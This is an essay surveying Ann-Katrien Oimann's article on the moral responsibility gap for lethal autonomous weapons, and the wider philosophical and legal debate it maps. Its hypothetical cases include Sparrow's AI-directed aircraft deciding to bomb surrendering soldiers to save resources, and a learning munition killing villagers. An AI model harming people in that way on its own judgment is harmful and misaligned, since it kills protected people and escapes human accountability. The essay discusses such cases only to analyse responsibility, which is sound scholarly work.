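# Ann-Katrien Oimann's "The Responsibility Gap and LAWS: a Critical Mapping of the Debate"

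## What problem does Oimann's article map?

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack human targets without further human intervention. When such a weapon kills the wrong people, it may be unclear who is to blame, and some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody is. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine has caused harm for which nobody can fairly hold any human or machine morally responsible. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), by Ann-Katrien Oimann, critically surveys the philosophical and legal literature on the claim that such gaps exist.

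Oimann wrote the article alone, at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels and KU Leuven, with a grant from Belgian Defence. The journal *Philosophy & Technology* published it online on 5 January 2023. She later chose to make it open access, according to a correction dated 18 January. The Academy lists the article under a project on whether autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons influence military ethics, which ran from September 2020 to November 2024.

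Her aim is to untangle a debate whose participants start from such different assumptions that it is hard to tell where they really contradict each other. She sorts them by three questions:

- Does a responsibility gap exist?
- If it does, is it a new moral problem?
- Can anything close it?

Diplomats have focused mostly on a different question, whether LAWS could obey the laws of war, for example by telling civilians from combatants or weighing the military value of an attack against the damage. Oimann points out that the answer depends on how the technology develops. The responsibility problem comes from the weapon's autonomy, so better engineering would not obviously remove it. A more accurate weapon would wrongly kill fewer people, but the question of who is responsible for the remaining wrongful deaths would still arise.

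### The argument from Matthias to Sparrow

Andreas Matthias began the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), with examples that included lifts and Mars rovers. He started from the principle, taken from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, that a person is responsible only for what she controls. Matthias takes control to mean that she knows the relevant facts, can freely form a decision, and can choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts.

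With ordinary machines, it is easy to identify who is in control. The manufacturer specifies in the operating manual what the device will do, which passes control to the operator. Matthias's most everyday example is a candle, which needs no written manual. I am responsible if I burn my house down with a candle that works normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Learning breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that picks its route using stored pictures of the terrain it has crossed and estimates of how hard each stretch was. The vehicle falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that led it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle based the fatal choice on data it gathered only after landing. In another of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic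 in an office tower strands an executive for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent that particular failure, because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation.

Matthias thinks more careful programming cannot prevent such errors, at least in systems that learn by trial and error while in use, because a system that explores must sometimes get things wrong. He also argues that programmers have gradually given up control. A conventional programmer can inspect every line of a program, but someone who trains a neural network gets a large matrix of numerical weights and can find out what the network has learned only by testing it. If the network keeps learning in the field, even those tests go out of date. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the program, so the designer no longer writes the code at all.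 Matthias describes this as a change in the programmer's role from "coder" to "creator of software organisms". He thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines, so society has to face cases in which nobody had enough control to bear the responsibility.

The lift's maker could certainly foresee that there would be failures, even if it could not foresee this one. Matthias argues in a footnote that a statistical fact about how well most lifts perform does not help to settle responsibility, because it is no guarantee against error. This is rather hasty, since we do sometimes blame people for running a known risk, even when they could not have said whom it would hurt. Matthias also allows that the maker might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular failure.

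Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the argument to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system does this for bad reasons (perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources), not because of a targeting error or confusion about orders. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow considers three possible defendants for the aircraft's attack.

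The programmers are the first candidates for blame, and they deserve it if they were negligent. But if they told the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it has accepted that risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

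Sparrow argues that at some degree of autonomy, it becomes unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible for what a weapon does. The officer seems a better candidate because armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts that comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but rejects it for weapons that choose their own targets, because the officer's orders influence what they do without determining it.

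That leaves the machine. Sparrow argues that we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires it to be able to suffer in a way we find morally compelling. Docking its wages or damaging its parts would not be enough. If a machine could suffer in that way, it would be a moral person, and there would be no point in sending it to die in place of soldiers.

Sparrow compares the resulting situation to the use of child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control fully but do not understand their actions well enough to bear the blame. He expects robot weapons to remain in this in-between position for the foreseeable future.

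The moral conclusion also needs the premise that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow calls this the least we owe an enemy, and thinks that without it we treat enemies like vermin. He grants that accidents happen in every war and that sometimes nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. An army could blame the officer anyway, but that would be unjust to the officer, so deploying the weapon wrongs either the officer or its potential victims.

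Sparrow and Matthias reach similar conclusions from different premises. Matthias's argument requires only a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict because it learns. Sparrow says autonomy involves more than unpredictability, and his case against blaming the officer depends on the weapon "really" choosing, a notion he admits remains somewhat mysterious. The difference matters in practice, because if an actual drone with image-recognition software is merely unpredictable, the officer may still be responsible by Sparrow's own comparison with artillery.

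### Which weapons raise the problem

Militaries and their critics often classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of selecting and attacking a target. With a human *in* the loop, as with remotely piloted aircraft, a person picks the target and directly controls the attack. With a human *on* the loop, the system can act by itself while a person supervises and can step in. Oimann's examples are Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, and the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The gun's classification is uncertain because it is unclear whether it alerts an operator before firing in practice. She also mentions Israel's Harop, a loitering munition, which circles over an area, searches for targets that meet set criteria and destroys those it finds.

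When humans are *out* of the loop, nobody supervises the individual attack. Oimann's example is the Kargu-2, a loitering drone that uses machine learning to classify objects. She says only that, according to a UN panel of experts on Libya, it may have hunted down retreating soldiers there without a data link to an operator.

Oimann notes that some critics of the scheme argue that the loop should include more than target selection and attack, because people still design the system, decide to deploy it and set the rules of engagement. On that wider view, humans are never entirely out of the loop. Sparrow, by contrast, expects faster combat and vulnerable radio links to push the human out of the narrow loop. He adds that a version of the same problem arises when a pilot nominally makes the decision to fire but relies on an AI system's friend-or-foe display.

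Since autonomy in weapons is not new, Oimann asks what makes LAWS distinctive, and answers with a combination of four factors:

1. The autonomy extends to the decision to kill, where most existing systems have it only in functions such as navigation or surveillance.
2. The weapon can go on the offensive and search for targets, where most automatic systems only counter incoming threats.
3. Its intended targets are people. Most automatic systems are meant to destroy equipment.
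4. It uses machine learning, so experience shapes its behaviour along with whatever rules its programmers wrote.

Oimann says that any one of these alone causes little alarm in international discussions, as do most combinations of two or three. Iron Dome can fire without human intervention, but only at projectiles and only in defence. The SGR-A1 can kill people, but it operates in a fixed zone where its task is to eliminate everything that enters. The task becomes much harder when a system combines all four in a town full of people. Fighters may not wear uniforms, so the system may have to infer from people's roles or behaviour who is a legitimate target. It needs large amounts of accurate data for this, and its designers have to define what counts as doing the job well, which is difficult in war.

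Two of the four factors, autonomy over the decision to kill and machine learning, weaken the human's control over the outcome and ability to foresee it. The other two, offensive use and human targets, mostly raise the stakes; Matthias found a responsibility gap even in the case of a lift, which involves neither. The usual definition of LAWS does not mention learning, so a weapon that follows fixed rules could count as one if it selects and attacks people by itself. Matthias's argument would be much weaker for such a weapon.

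Oimann's account of the technology dates from 2022. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said in late November 2026 that armed drones able to strike targets independently had been used in a few instances in conflict zones but had not been widely rolled out. There is still no binding treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on one, but a week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any one country can block a result. CNA's report under the same headline (2026) attributes the weakened text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and adds that the text leaves open whether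 any future measures would be legally binding. Belgium, whose defence establishment funded Oimann's research, was among seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations.

### Hard cases and the narrow sense of the gap

Many wrongful deaths that LAWS might cause would raise no puzzle about responsibility. If an engineer deliberately programs a weapon to target civilians, or an operator sends it on an unlawful attack, that person is using the weapon as a tool and is to blame. Oimann calls these easy cases. In a hard case, LAWS cause harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Such a case creates a responsibility gap only if no human involved can or should bear responsibility, which is the point in dispute.

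In an invented hard case, an army wants to stop enemy fighters who carry weapons along a mountain track at night, and a commander sends up a loitering munition that learns. The manufacturer has tested it thoroughly and told the army its error rate. The operator is properly trained. The commander has good intelligence that the villagers have left, and has limited the munition to a small area and a few hours. But its software has adjusted over earlier flights to how fighters move in this terrain, and tonight it classifies four villagers, who have come back for their animals, as fighters. It kills them, though nobody intended their deaths or skipped a check.

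In a real case, fault would seldom be so easy to rule out, and an investigator might well ask whether the army should have let the software keep learning between flights. But the example stipulates that everyone took due care, so the argument from Matthias and Sparrow applies as before. The programmers could not predict this classification, the commander chose the place and time but not these four people, and the munition is not a moral agent.

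Oimann reads those who believe in the gap as claiming only that it is impossible to attribute "individual, moral, outcome (retrospective) responsibility to users" for events that LAWS cause. *Individual* means that blaming the army as a body would not fill the gap. *Moral* means that a legal duty to pay compensation would not fill it either. *Outcome*, or retrospective, responsibility is responsibility after the event for the deaths themselves, as opposed to the duties people had beforehand, such as the manufacturer's duty to test. *Users* covers operators, commanders and the political authorities who decide on deployment. In the invented case, even if the state paid the families and the manufacturer withdrew the munition, this gap would remain as long as nobody could fairly blame the commander or another user for the four deaths.

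Oimann leaves aside the philosophical dispute over what moral responsibility consists in because, she says, writers on LAWS seldom discuss it. The line between users and developers is also unclear. Developers now make some of the targeting decisions that only users made with older weapons, so, according to Oimann, they too could be responsible for the weapon's use.

Matthias and Sparrow wrote about a wider gap than this narrow one. Matthias asks about manufacturers and programmers as well as operators, and Sparrow's conclusion requires that *nobody* can be held responsible. Oimann's introduction also describes the gap in this wider way. Suppose a programmer were morally responsible for the villagers' deaths purely as the munition's designer. The narrow gap would remain, because no user would be responsible. But Sparrow's condition for a just war would be satisfied, and his argument against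 deploying the weapon would fail. The narrow gap is therefore easier to establish than the wide one, but it supports fewer conclusions.

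## Why do philosophers disagree about whether the gap exists and whether it is new?

Oimann attributes much of the dispute over whether a responsibility gap exists to people talking past each other. Writers mean different kinds of responsibility, confuse the gap with an older problem about groups, and disagree about whether LAWS are more like tools or soldiers.

### Whose responsibility, and for what?

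Oimann says that most legal systems blame a machine's developers if it does not work as specified, and its users if it does but they deploy it unlawfully. In a hard case, perhaps neither rule applies.

Some philosophers deny that this leaves nobody responsible. According to Oimann, Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that we can always hold responsible those who risked the harm or made some minimal causal contribution to it. Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini point to computer scientists, engineers and organisations, who had duties before anything went wrong. Oimann replies that both groups answer the wrong question, because the gap in her narrow sense concerns users' responsibility after the event. A manufacturer's responsibility for making a rifle safe does not remove the soldier's responsibility for how he uses it. Similarly, we cannot infer from an engineer's duty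 to test LAWS whether any user is to blame for a death.

This reply works fairly well against Marino and Tamburrini. An engineer who neglected a duty to test may well be to blame for what follows, but in a hard case nobody neglected any duty, so pointing to one does not identify anyone to blame.

Oimann's argument is less convincing against Köhler, Roughley and Sauer. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, takes them to be writing about accountability, meaning whom we can justly blame or praise for something that has already happened. The phrase "those who risked harm" also seems to include a commander who launches an armed machine knowing that it sometimes makes mistakes. If taking that risk is enough to make the commander responsible, even the narrow gap closes. Oimann would need to argue that it is not enough when the risk is reasonable, and a definition can't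 establish that. Her definition also sets aside, without refuting, the claim that *somebody*, user or not, is always to blame, which is the claim that Matthias and Sparrow denied.

She is right, though, that the word "responsibility" covers several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the gap is a set of problems. Danaher summarises these in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) as possible gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and people's willingness to take active responsibility for the future. In the invented hard case, an army could hold an open inquiry into the deaths of the four villagers, and so give a public account of them, without finding anyone culpable.

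### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of assigning responsibility for a harm to which many people contributed. Dennis Thompson reportedly coined the phrase for public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. The problem seems to apply to LAWS, which involve programmers, suppliers, testers, planners and commanders. Some writers say that the involvement of so many people causes the responsibility gap or widens it.

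Oimann thinks the number of people involved is irrelevant, partly because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. If five officers each knowingly approve an unlawful strike, each is as much to blame as if she had approved it alone. Oimann also argues that in a typical case of many hands, the group is still responsible. A defence ministry might buy a dangerous weapon through a long series of small decisions, none of them seriously wrong. We could then blame the ministry, though it would be unfair to blame any one official for the whole result. Even records of exactly what each official did would not settle what it is fair to blame them for.

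The contrast depends on whether groups can bear moral responsibility, a question that philosophers dispute and Oimann leaves aside. If we cannot morally blame a ministry, for example, then some cases of many hands also end with nobody responsible, and they differ from the responsibility gap only in how they arise. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer see no gap in such cases, without appealing to group responsibility. They say that if many people each contributed a little, we should hold each of them accountable to a small degree.

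A simpler way to separate the two problems is to consider a case with only one person. Königs imagines an engineer who designs, builds, programs and operates an autonomous vehicle alone. In his version, she makes no effort to anticipate risks, the vehicle injures bystanders, and she is plainly to blame. If she had instead taken every reasonable precaution, we could still ask whether anyone was responsible for the injuries, even though she worked alone.

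### Tools or soldiers

The international lawyer Marco Sassòli holds that there is no continuum between weapons and humans, because humans are subjects and weapons are objects. He and Patrick Nagler would therefore treat civilian deaths from LAWS like civilian deaths from any conventional weapon. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, goes further and says that there are essentially no autonomous systems, only tools that people have made. On this view, a machine's "decision" is a human decision that takes effect later, and humans bear full responsibility for it.

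David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, thinks that some advanced systems replace the user of a tool, not the tool. Such a system resembles a soldier, since it gets a goal and has some discretion about how to reach it. Writers who take this view often conclude that humans can no longer be fully responsible. Oimann thinks that an author's belief in the gap depends largely on whether the author prefers to compare these systems to tools or to soldiers.

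But neither comparison settles the matter. Tools sometimes kill people without anyone being at fault, as when a well-maintained rifle bursts. And Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, accept something close to the soldier comparison but still deny the gap. They draw the opposite conclusion from Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group led by Joseph Kony, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller say Kony and his adult lieutenants are undoubtedly responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give even a permissible task to someone who is not yet competent, like letting a learner drive alone.

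This shows that commanders are to blame if they deploy a machine they should know is unfit, but it does not resolve the hard case, where the commander had good evidence that the munition was fit.

Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024), replying to Isaac Taylor's *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, wants to bring the discussion back to how armies work. He argues that, despite the hype about autonomy, in almost every case one or more humans will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. Their responsibility for the decision is hard to deny, since somebody ordered the munition launched. But Sparrow disputes that they are responsible for everything that follows. A person can be fully responsible for a decision without being to blame for every result, particularly one she had good reason to think very unlikely.

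Königs challenges believers in the gap on different grounds. He argues that they must surely accept that a machine's autonomy does not excuse anyone who was negligent, reckless or malicious, so a gap can arise only when everyone took due care. But if everyone takes due care with a conventional machine and it still hurts someone, we don't blame anybody either. Königs says nobody has specified human behaviour that would be blameworthy if it led a conventional machine to cause harm, but blameless if the machine were autonomous.

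Sparrow could answer that this is the wrong comparison. His imaginary aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers, and a court would have convicted a human pilot who did that, but the aircraft has no pilot. Johannes Himmelreich uses the same comparison to define a responsibility gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what a machine did, but a human who had done the same thing would have been. Königs objects that this depends on which human we imagine. A pilot who bombed the soldiers out of spite would be guilty, but one who honestly failed to see their white flags might not be. That seems right, so it matters why the machine acted as it did. The munition that mistakes villagers for fighters resembles the pilot who missed the flags, so it is weaker evidence for a gap than Sparrow's aircraft is.

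### Gaps that war already has

Even if the gap exists, it may not be a new moral problem. Patrick Taylor Smith argues that LAWS may act in ways their commanders neither ordered nor could have anticipated, but that human soldiers do too. He also argues that deaths for which nobody is accountable are already routine in war. Dan Saxon finds it ironic that critics worry about autonomous drones when "we tolerate similar gaps for other kinds of complex weaponry".

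If a soldier disobeys orders and shoots a prisoner, the soldier is to blame even if the commander is not. A better example for Smith would be a case in which nobody is to blame, such as an honest mistake. Kevin Jon Heller uses examples of this kind in a 2023 article defending autonomous weapons. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he believes it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, even if the vehicle turns out to be full of civilians. Heller argues that accidents with LAWS are no different, and that we should worry about the gaps they create only if these are larger than the gaps we already have with human soldiers. He expects them to be smaller, because he expects LAWS to misidentify fewer targets.

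Fewer mistakes would not guarantee a smaller gap, though. Suppose that in some campaign human soldiers would wrongfully kill 20 people, 12 through crimes and 8 through honest mistakes. Suppose also that LAWS in their place would wrongfully kill only 10 and that, as Sparrow argues, nobody would be responsible for any of those deaths. Wrongful deaths would halve, but deaths for which nobody is responsible would rise from 8 to 10.

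Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), replies to Heller. She grants that war already has an accountability gap but denies that we have to accept it. In her view it persists partly because the law of war crimes mainly targets intended harm, and partly because governments lack the will to deal with unintended harm. Calling a strike that kills civilians a "mistake" can hide a failure of the whole system. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of how everyone involved in such a strike can feel innocent, because the analyst thinks the commander pushed for a low casualty estimate and the commander thinks the estimate was sound.

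Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors, and people and machines increasingly make the errors together. She cites a report by the magazine +972 on Lavender, a system that marks people as targets for the Israeli military. One source told the magazine that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. It would be odd to attribute a wrongful death in such a case solely to human error or solely to machine error.

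Bo writes about criminal responsibility, and Smith's point is partly moral, so they do not directly contradict each other. Smith and Heller have a good answer to anyone who objects to LAWS merely because no one will be blamed for some deaths, but not to someone who wants fewer such deaths from every kind of weapon.

### Harms as accidents

One can also deny that there is a new problem by saying that these deaths are accidents. Oimann attributes this view to Köhler, who compares AI systems to animals that people train and use, such as police dogs and racehorses. If a handler skips the necessary precautions and the dog bites a bystander, the handler is responsible. If everyone took due care and the dog bites someone anyway, perhaps nobody is responsible, and Köhler thinks it is inappropriate to call this a responsibility gap.

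Simpson and Müller develop the idea further, starting with the example of a bridge. The engineers must build it to a minimum level of reliability, the *tolerance level*, which might specify temperatures from −20 to +50 °C and vehicles of up to five tons. The engineers are responsible if the bridge falls because they put too much sand in the concrete, and the driver is responsible if it falls under a seven-ton truck. But nobody is at fault if the bridge falls and kills people in a flood after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years (Oimann says 100), provided that protecting against such rain would have wasted money better spent elsewhere.

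For LAWS, the tolerance level is an error rate. Suppose a regulator permits one wrongful strike per 1,000 engagements, and an army uses the weapon in 5,000. The expected number of wrongful strikes is five. On the accident view, as Oimann describes it, nobody is responsible for those five if the engineers met the standard and the commanders kept to the approved conditions.

Simpson and Müller themselves make the slightly weaker claim that nobody is *blameworthy*. They discuss an antimalarial drug that makes a small proportion of patients hallucinate. The company that sells it knows this will happen, so it is responsible and may owe compensation, but it has done nothing wrong if the drug is worth having and meets the required standard. By analogy, the army might owe something to the victims of the five strikes. So their view does not strictly support the claim that nobody is responsible, unless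 responsibility just means blame.

They require the regulator's number to meet two conditions. LAWS must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. If human soldiers would have made eight wrongful strikes in those 5,000 engagements, five is an improvement. But if the engineers could feasibly have got the number down to three, the standard was too lax and somebody is to blame.

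The accident view is attractive because it applies the same rules to LAWS as to bridges and drugs, and gives people definite duties to set a standard, build to it, test for it and stay within it. It also explains why we might deeply regret the five strikes and still not look for someone to blame.

It is much harder to apply than the bridge example suggests. If each engagement carries an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of a wrongful strike, there is about a 13 percent chance of eight or more wrongful strikes in 5,000 engagements, so an army that counts eight cannot tell from that number alone whether the weapon was substandard or the army was unlucky. The error rate also depends on where the army fights. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) gives the example of a rifle, which may jam less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp or a sandy desert. A weapon that keeps learning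 may have a different error rate in use than it had in testing. According to Bo, states have also not agreed on an acceptable error rate.

Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), objects on philosophical grounds that an accident is a malfunction, whereas a truly autonomous machine can do something terrible while functioning as designed. Simpson and Müller partly anticipate this. They apply the tolerance level to machines whose goals the programmers have fixed, and use the argument about child soldiers for machines that come close to choosing their own goals. So on their view, Sparrow's aircraft would not be an accident, and whoever sent it would be responsible.

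### Would a gap matter?

Königs also argues that we need not worry much about responsibility gaps even if they exist. One worry is that people will be careless if nobody can blame, sue or punish them. He replies that gaps arise only when people have been careful, so it is still fair to blame and punish the careless. This reply is sound but incomplete, because a threat of blame deters people only if investigators can find out who was careless, and Bo's account of targeting suggests that they often can't.

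Sparrow's main worry was about justice in war. Königs answers that an army can distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and use the least harmful means available, whether or not anyone would be responsible if it failed. Sparrow's remaining argument is that respect for our enemies requires someone to be responsible for their deaths. Königs thinks that the symbolic meaning of using a weapon matters little compared with even one life it might save, and that an army could show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the people its machines killed. The point about lives is strong if LAWS do save them. The suggestion about monuments is less persuasive, because a monument may not console a family who wants someone to answer for a death.

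Champagne thinks Königs's position is incoherent because a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition. But Königs defines a gap as a case where nobody is responsible because the machine is autonomous, so he can reasonably ask whether gaps are bad. He says he would deny that gaps exist if the definition required them to be problematic. So he and Champagne disagree largely about what the term means.

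Danaher goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome a gap when we face tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may feel guilty whichever she picks, and other people may blame her unfairly. If she passes the choice to a colleague, the colleague suffers instead. A machine would not suffer, so Danaher thinks delegating to it can be a less painful way to cope, provided we don't then insist on tracing the responsibility back to a human. He limits this argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and he warns that people who delegate too much may lose their capacity for moral judgement.

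Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher answers that delegating can be blameless even when making the choice would leave a moral stain, much as two parties can reasonably send a dispute to an arbitrator. He also doubts that anyone should be blamed for a truly tragic choice.

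Danaher's main examples are medical, and it is unclear how far they apply to weapons. Deciding whether to destroy an ammunition dump when civilians live next door might be a tragic choice, but mistaking villagers for fighters is not one, because no obligation competes with the obligation to leave them alone. His argument therefore gives no reason to welcome a gap in the invented hard case.

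## Can the gap be closed?

If a responsibility gap exists, no user is to blame for what the weapon did. Apart from the accident view, which explains the gap away, Oimann finds four kinds of proposal for closing it, and she objects to all four. Some writers want to trace the causes of the harm better, and some want to agree in advance who will answer for it. Others would blame the machine, and still others would share responsibility among the people who work with it.

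### Tracing the causes

Some writers think the main problem is the one Matthias saw in neural networks, that even their makers cannot tell what they have learned. On this view, if engineers could open this "black box" and trace every link between cause and effect, they would find whoever is responsible. Dan Saxon goes further and suggests that autonomous drones' recordings may eventually make it easier to establish individual criminal responsibility.

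Oimann replies that these writers mistake a moral question for a causal one. A perfect record shows, at best, who or what caused the harm. That will not close the gap, because a weak causal link does not excuse anyone by itself and so did not create the gap. For example, an officer who gives an order usually leaves her subordinates some freedom in how they carry it out, yet moral responsibility for the result still passes up the chain of command.

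In the invented hard case, the munition's log might show that it classified the four villagers as fighters because they were walking in single file at night. Investigators would then know exactly what had happened, but the commander would be no more to blame, because there was no way for the commander to know it beforehand.

The log would matter for the *next* flight, though, because once the army knows that the munition makes this mistake, nobody who sends it back to the same track can plead ignorance. Records can also show that a case only looked hard because somebody's carelessness went unnoticed. So technical work could make hard cases rarer, even if we cannot use it to determine whom to blame in those that remain.

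### Agreeing in advance who will answer

Legislators could instead decide who must answer for the harm without asking who was at fault. Under strict liability, a person is liable for a harm whether or not she was careless, and some writers would extend this to criminal law. Others would use tort law, which lets victims sue for damages, or would hold the state responsible. The state that launched the munition would then have to compensate the villagers' families.

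Two proposals rely on someone volunteering to take responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest a "blank check", in which a person who understands the risks accepts responsibility for whatever a military robot does. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call their version a "moral gambit", in which the person accepts responsibility even for effects that nobody intended or could have predicted. If the commander in the hard case had accepted responsibility for the munition before it flew, she would have to answer for the four deaths under either proposal.

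Taddeo and Blanchard want institutions to make sure that people take the gambit on fair terms. Bartek Chomanski doubts that this is feasible, given the incentives in real militaries. A captain may not feel free to refuse a gambit if her promotion depends on the colonel who proposes it, and the colonel has an obvious reason to want her to take it.

Oimann objects that all these proposals correct a bad outcome regardless of whether anyone is culpable. They can settle who pays, but victims may still feel resentment that money does not satisfy. She draws on John Danaher's 2016 argument about the *retribution gap*, his term for a wish to punish someone for a harm when there is no fitting person to punish. Danaher starts from psychological evidence that people are innate retributivists, who look for someone to punish when a morally harmful outcome occurs. He argues that robots will cause more such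 outcomes as they take over more tasks, and that often neither the robot nor any human will be a suitable candidate for punishment. Oimann concludes that a thorough solution has to make both compensation and retribution possible.

This objection works better against compensation schemes than against the volunteers. A commander who has written a blank check offers herself for blame, and perhaps punishment, so the families would have someone to blame. But she does not seem to deserve it. If I guarantee a friend's loan and he gambles the money away, I have to pay the bank, but I did not gamble. Similarly, the commander's promise might make it fair to demand an explanation or even her resignation, but it is hard to see how it could make her culpable for a killing she had no reason to expect.

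Steven Kraaijeveld replies to Danaher that retributive intuitions are no guide to blame. If a robot causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame, a strong wish to punish someone does not justify punishing anyone.

Oimann has since defended a similar view. In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2025) separate the philosophical question of who can rightly be held responsible from the psychological questions of whom people tend to blame and how responsible those blamed feel. They warn against using answers to the psychological questions to settle the philosophical one. But then the families' resentment cannot show that the moral gap is still open, and forgiveness could not close it either.

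Oimann's objection to the practical arrangements does not really depend on Danaher's retribution gap, because paying for a harm is different from being to blame for it, regardless of how people feel. The retribution gap is better understood as a separate social problem. People who cannot find a culprit may blame someone innocent, and an army that wants the matter closed may help them.

### Blaming the machine

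People who want someone to blame may be willing to blame a machine. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented participants in Japan, Germany and the United States with Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Oimann and Salatino report that the participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible.

Some academics think that AI systems could themselves be responsible. Christian List, who compares AI systems to group agents such as companies, is among those who hold that the responsibility of a sufficiently autonomous system cannot be reduced to that of the people who made it. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor make a legal version of the argument. A crime normally requires a forbidden act and a mental element, such as intention, and they argue that certain AI systems could meet both requirements under some conditions.

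Daniel Tigard addresses the problem of punishing machines. He accepts that they cannot suffer as we do, but says we can still impose sanctions on them by limiting where they operate, withdrawing permissions or rewriting bad code. A system that learns might improve as a result.

Oimann agrees with these writers that LAWS are more than tools, and she thinks they may be closer to soldiers than we first assume. Her example, from Merel Ekelhof's research on how air forces make decisions, is an F-16 that attacks a military base with GPS-guided bombs. Before take-off, other air force staff plan the mission in detail and validate the target. The pilot's main job is to fly to an area from which the bomb can reach the target. He enters the target's coordinates and the aircraft's position into the bomb's computer, which suggests the best time for release, and then he presses a switch. He does not need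 to see the target, since the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. According to Ekelhof, an F-16 pilot does not normally decide autonomously to attack anything.

Soldiers have less discretion than we imagine, and Oimann adds that machines are taking over their jobs. Some systems now replace human border guards, whereas older ones were equipment for the guards to use.

I find the example striking, but it narrows the difference from one side only.

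Some soldiers have little room to decide, but that doesn't show that any machine has moral understanding. A pilot ordered to bomb a base can still refuse to press the switch. If he learned on the way that refugees had moved into the base and he bombed it anyway, we would blame him, however little discretion his orders left him. So the amount of discretion he has cannot be what makes him a moral agent.

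Oimann also denies that LAWS are moral agents, on the grounds that their original programming and hardware still limit what they can decide. This reason seems weak, because biology and upbringing limit people's decisions too. A better reason is that the munition does not understand that killing villagers is wrong. Tigard's sanctions do not require that understanding. After the four deaths, the army might sensibly ground the munition and retrain it, but it would also withdraw a batch of faulty rifles without this counting as punishment.

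### People and machines together

Sven Nyholm thinks the gap appears only because we picture the robot as acting alone. He says a military robot exercises "supervised and deferential collaborative agency", meaning it works with humans and under their authority. He compares it to a child who does some gardening at a parent's suggestion while the parent watches to make sure it is done properly. The robot may do most of the work, but humans gave it the task, and they would change its software or stop using it if it behaved badly. Nyholm concludes that the humans bear significant responsibility. Jai Galliott agrees that everyone involved keeps a share of responsibility, even people who lacked complete control, but he would also allow machines a share.

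Oimann classes Nyholm's view as collective responsibility, though Nyholm places responsibility on individual humans, depending on their position in the hierarchy. The philosopher Seumas Miller has long understood collective responsibility in a similarly individualist way, as something that people hold jointly. Miller (2025) applies this idea to autonomous weapons in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*. In a separate article, Miller argues that a self-learning weapon's unpredictability need not make its use morally unacceptable if the conditions of use are restricted enough.

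Because people and machines increasingly make targeting errors together, Bo wants accountability for the errors of the whole system. That is a sensible way to investigate most real strikes, but in the hard case no human made an error. Nyholm can say that the commander started the collaboration, and the commander is surely responsible for that. But if a well-supervised child puts a spade through a cable that nobody knew was there, the parent may have to pay for the repair without being to blame for the damage. Nyholm's account identifies who should answer questions about the villagers' deaths, but it does not yet give a reason to blame them.

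### The commander's control

The existing legal doctrine of *command responsibility* makes military superiors answerable for their subordinates' crimes if the superiors failed to prevent or punish them. Several writers would extend it to LAWS, because a commander still decides where, when, how and against whom the weapon may use force.

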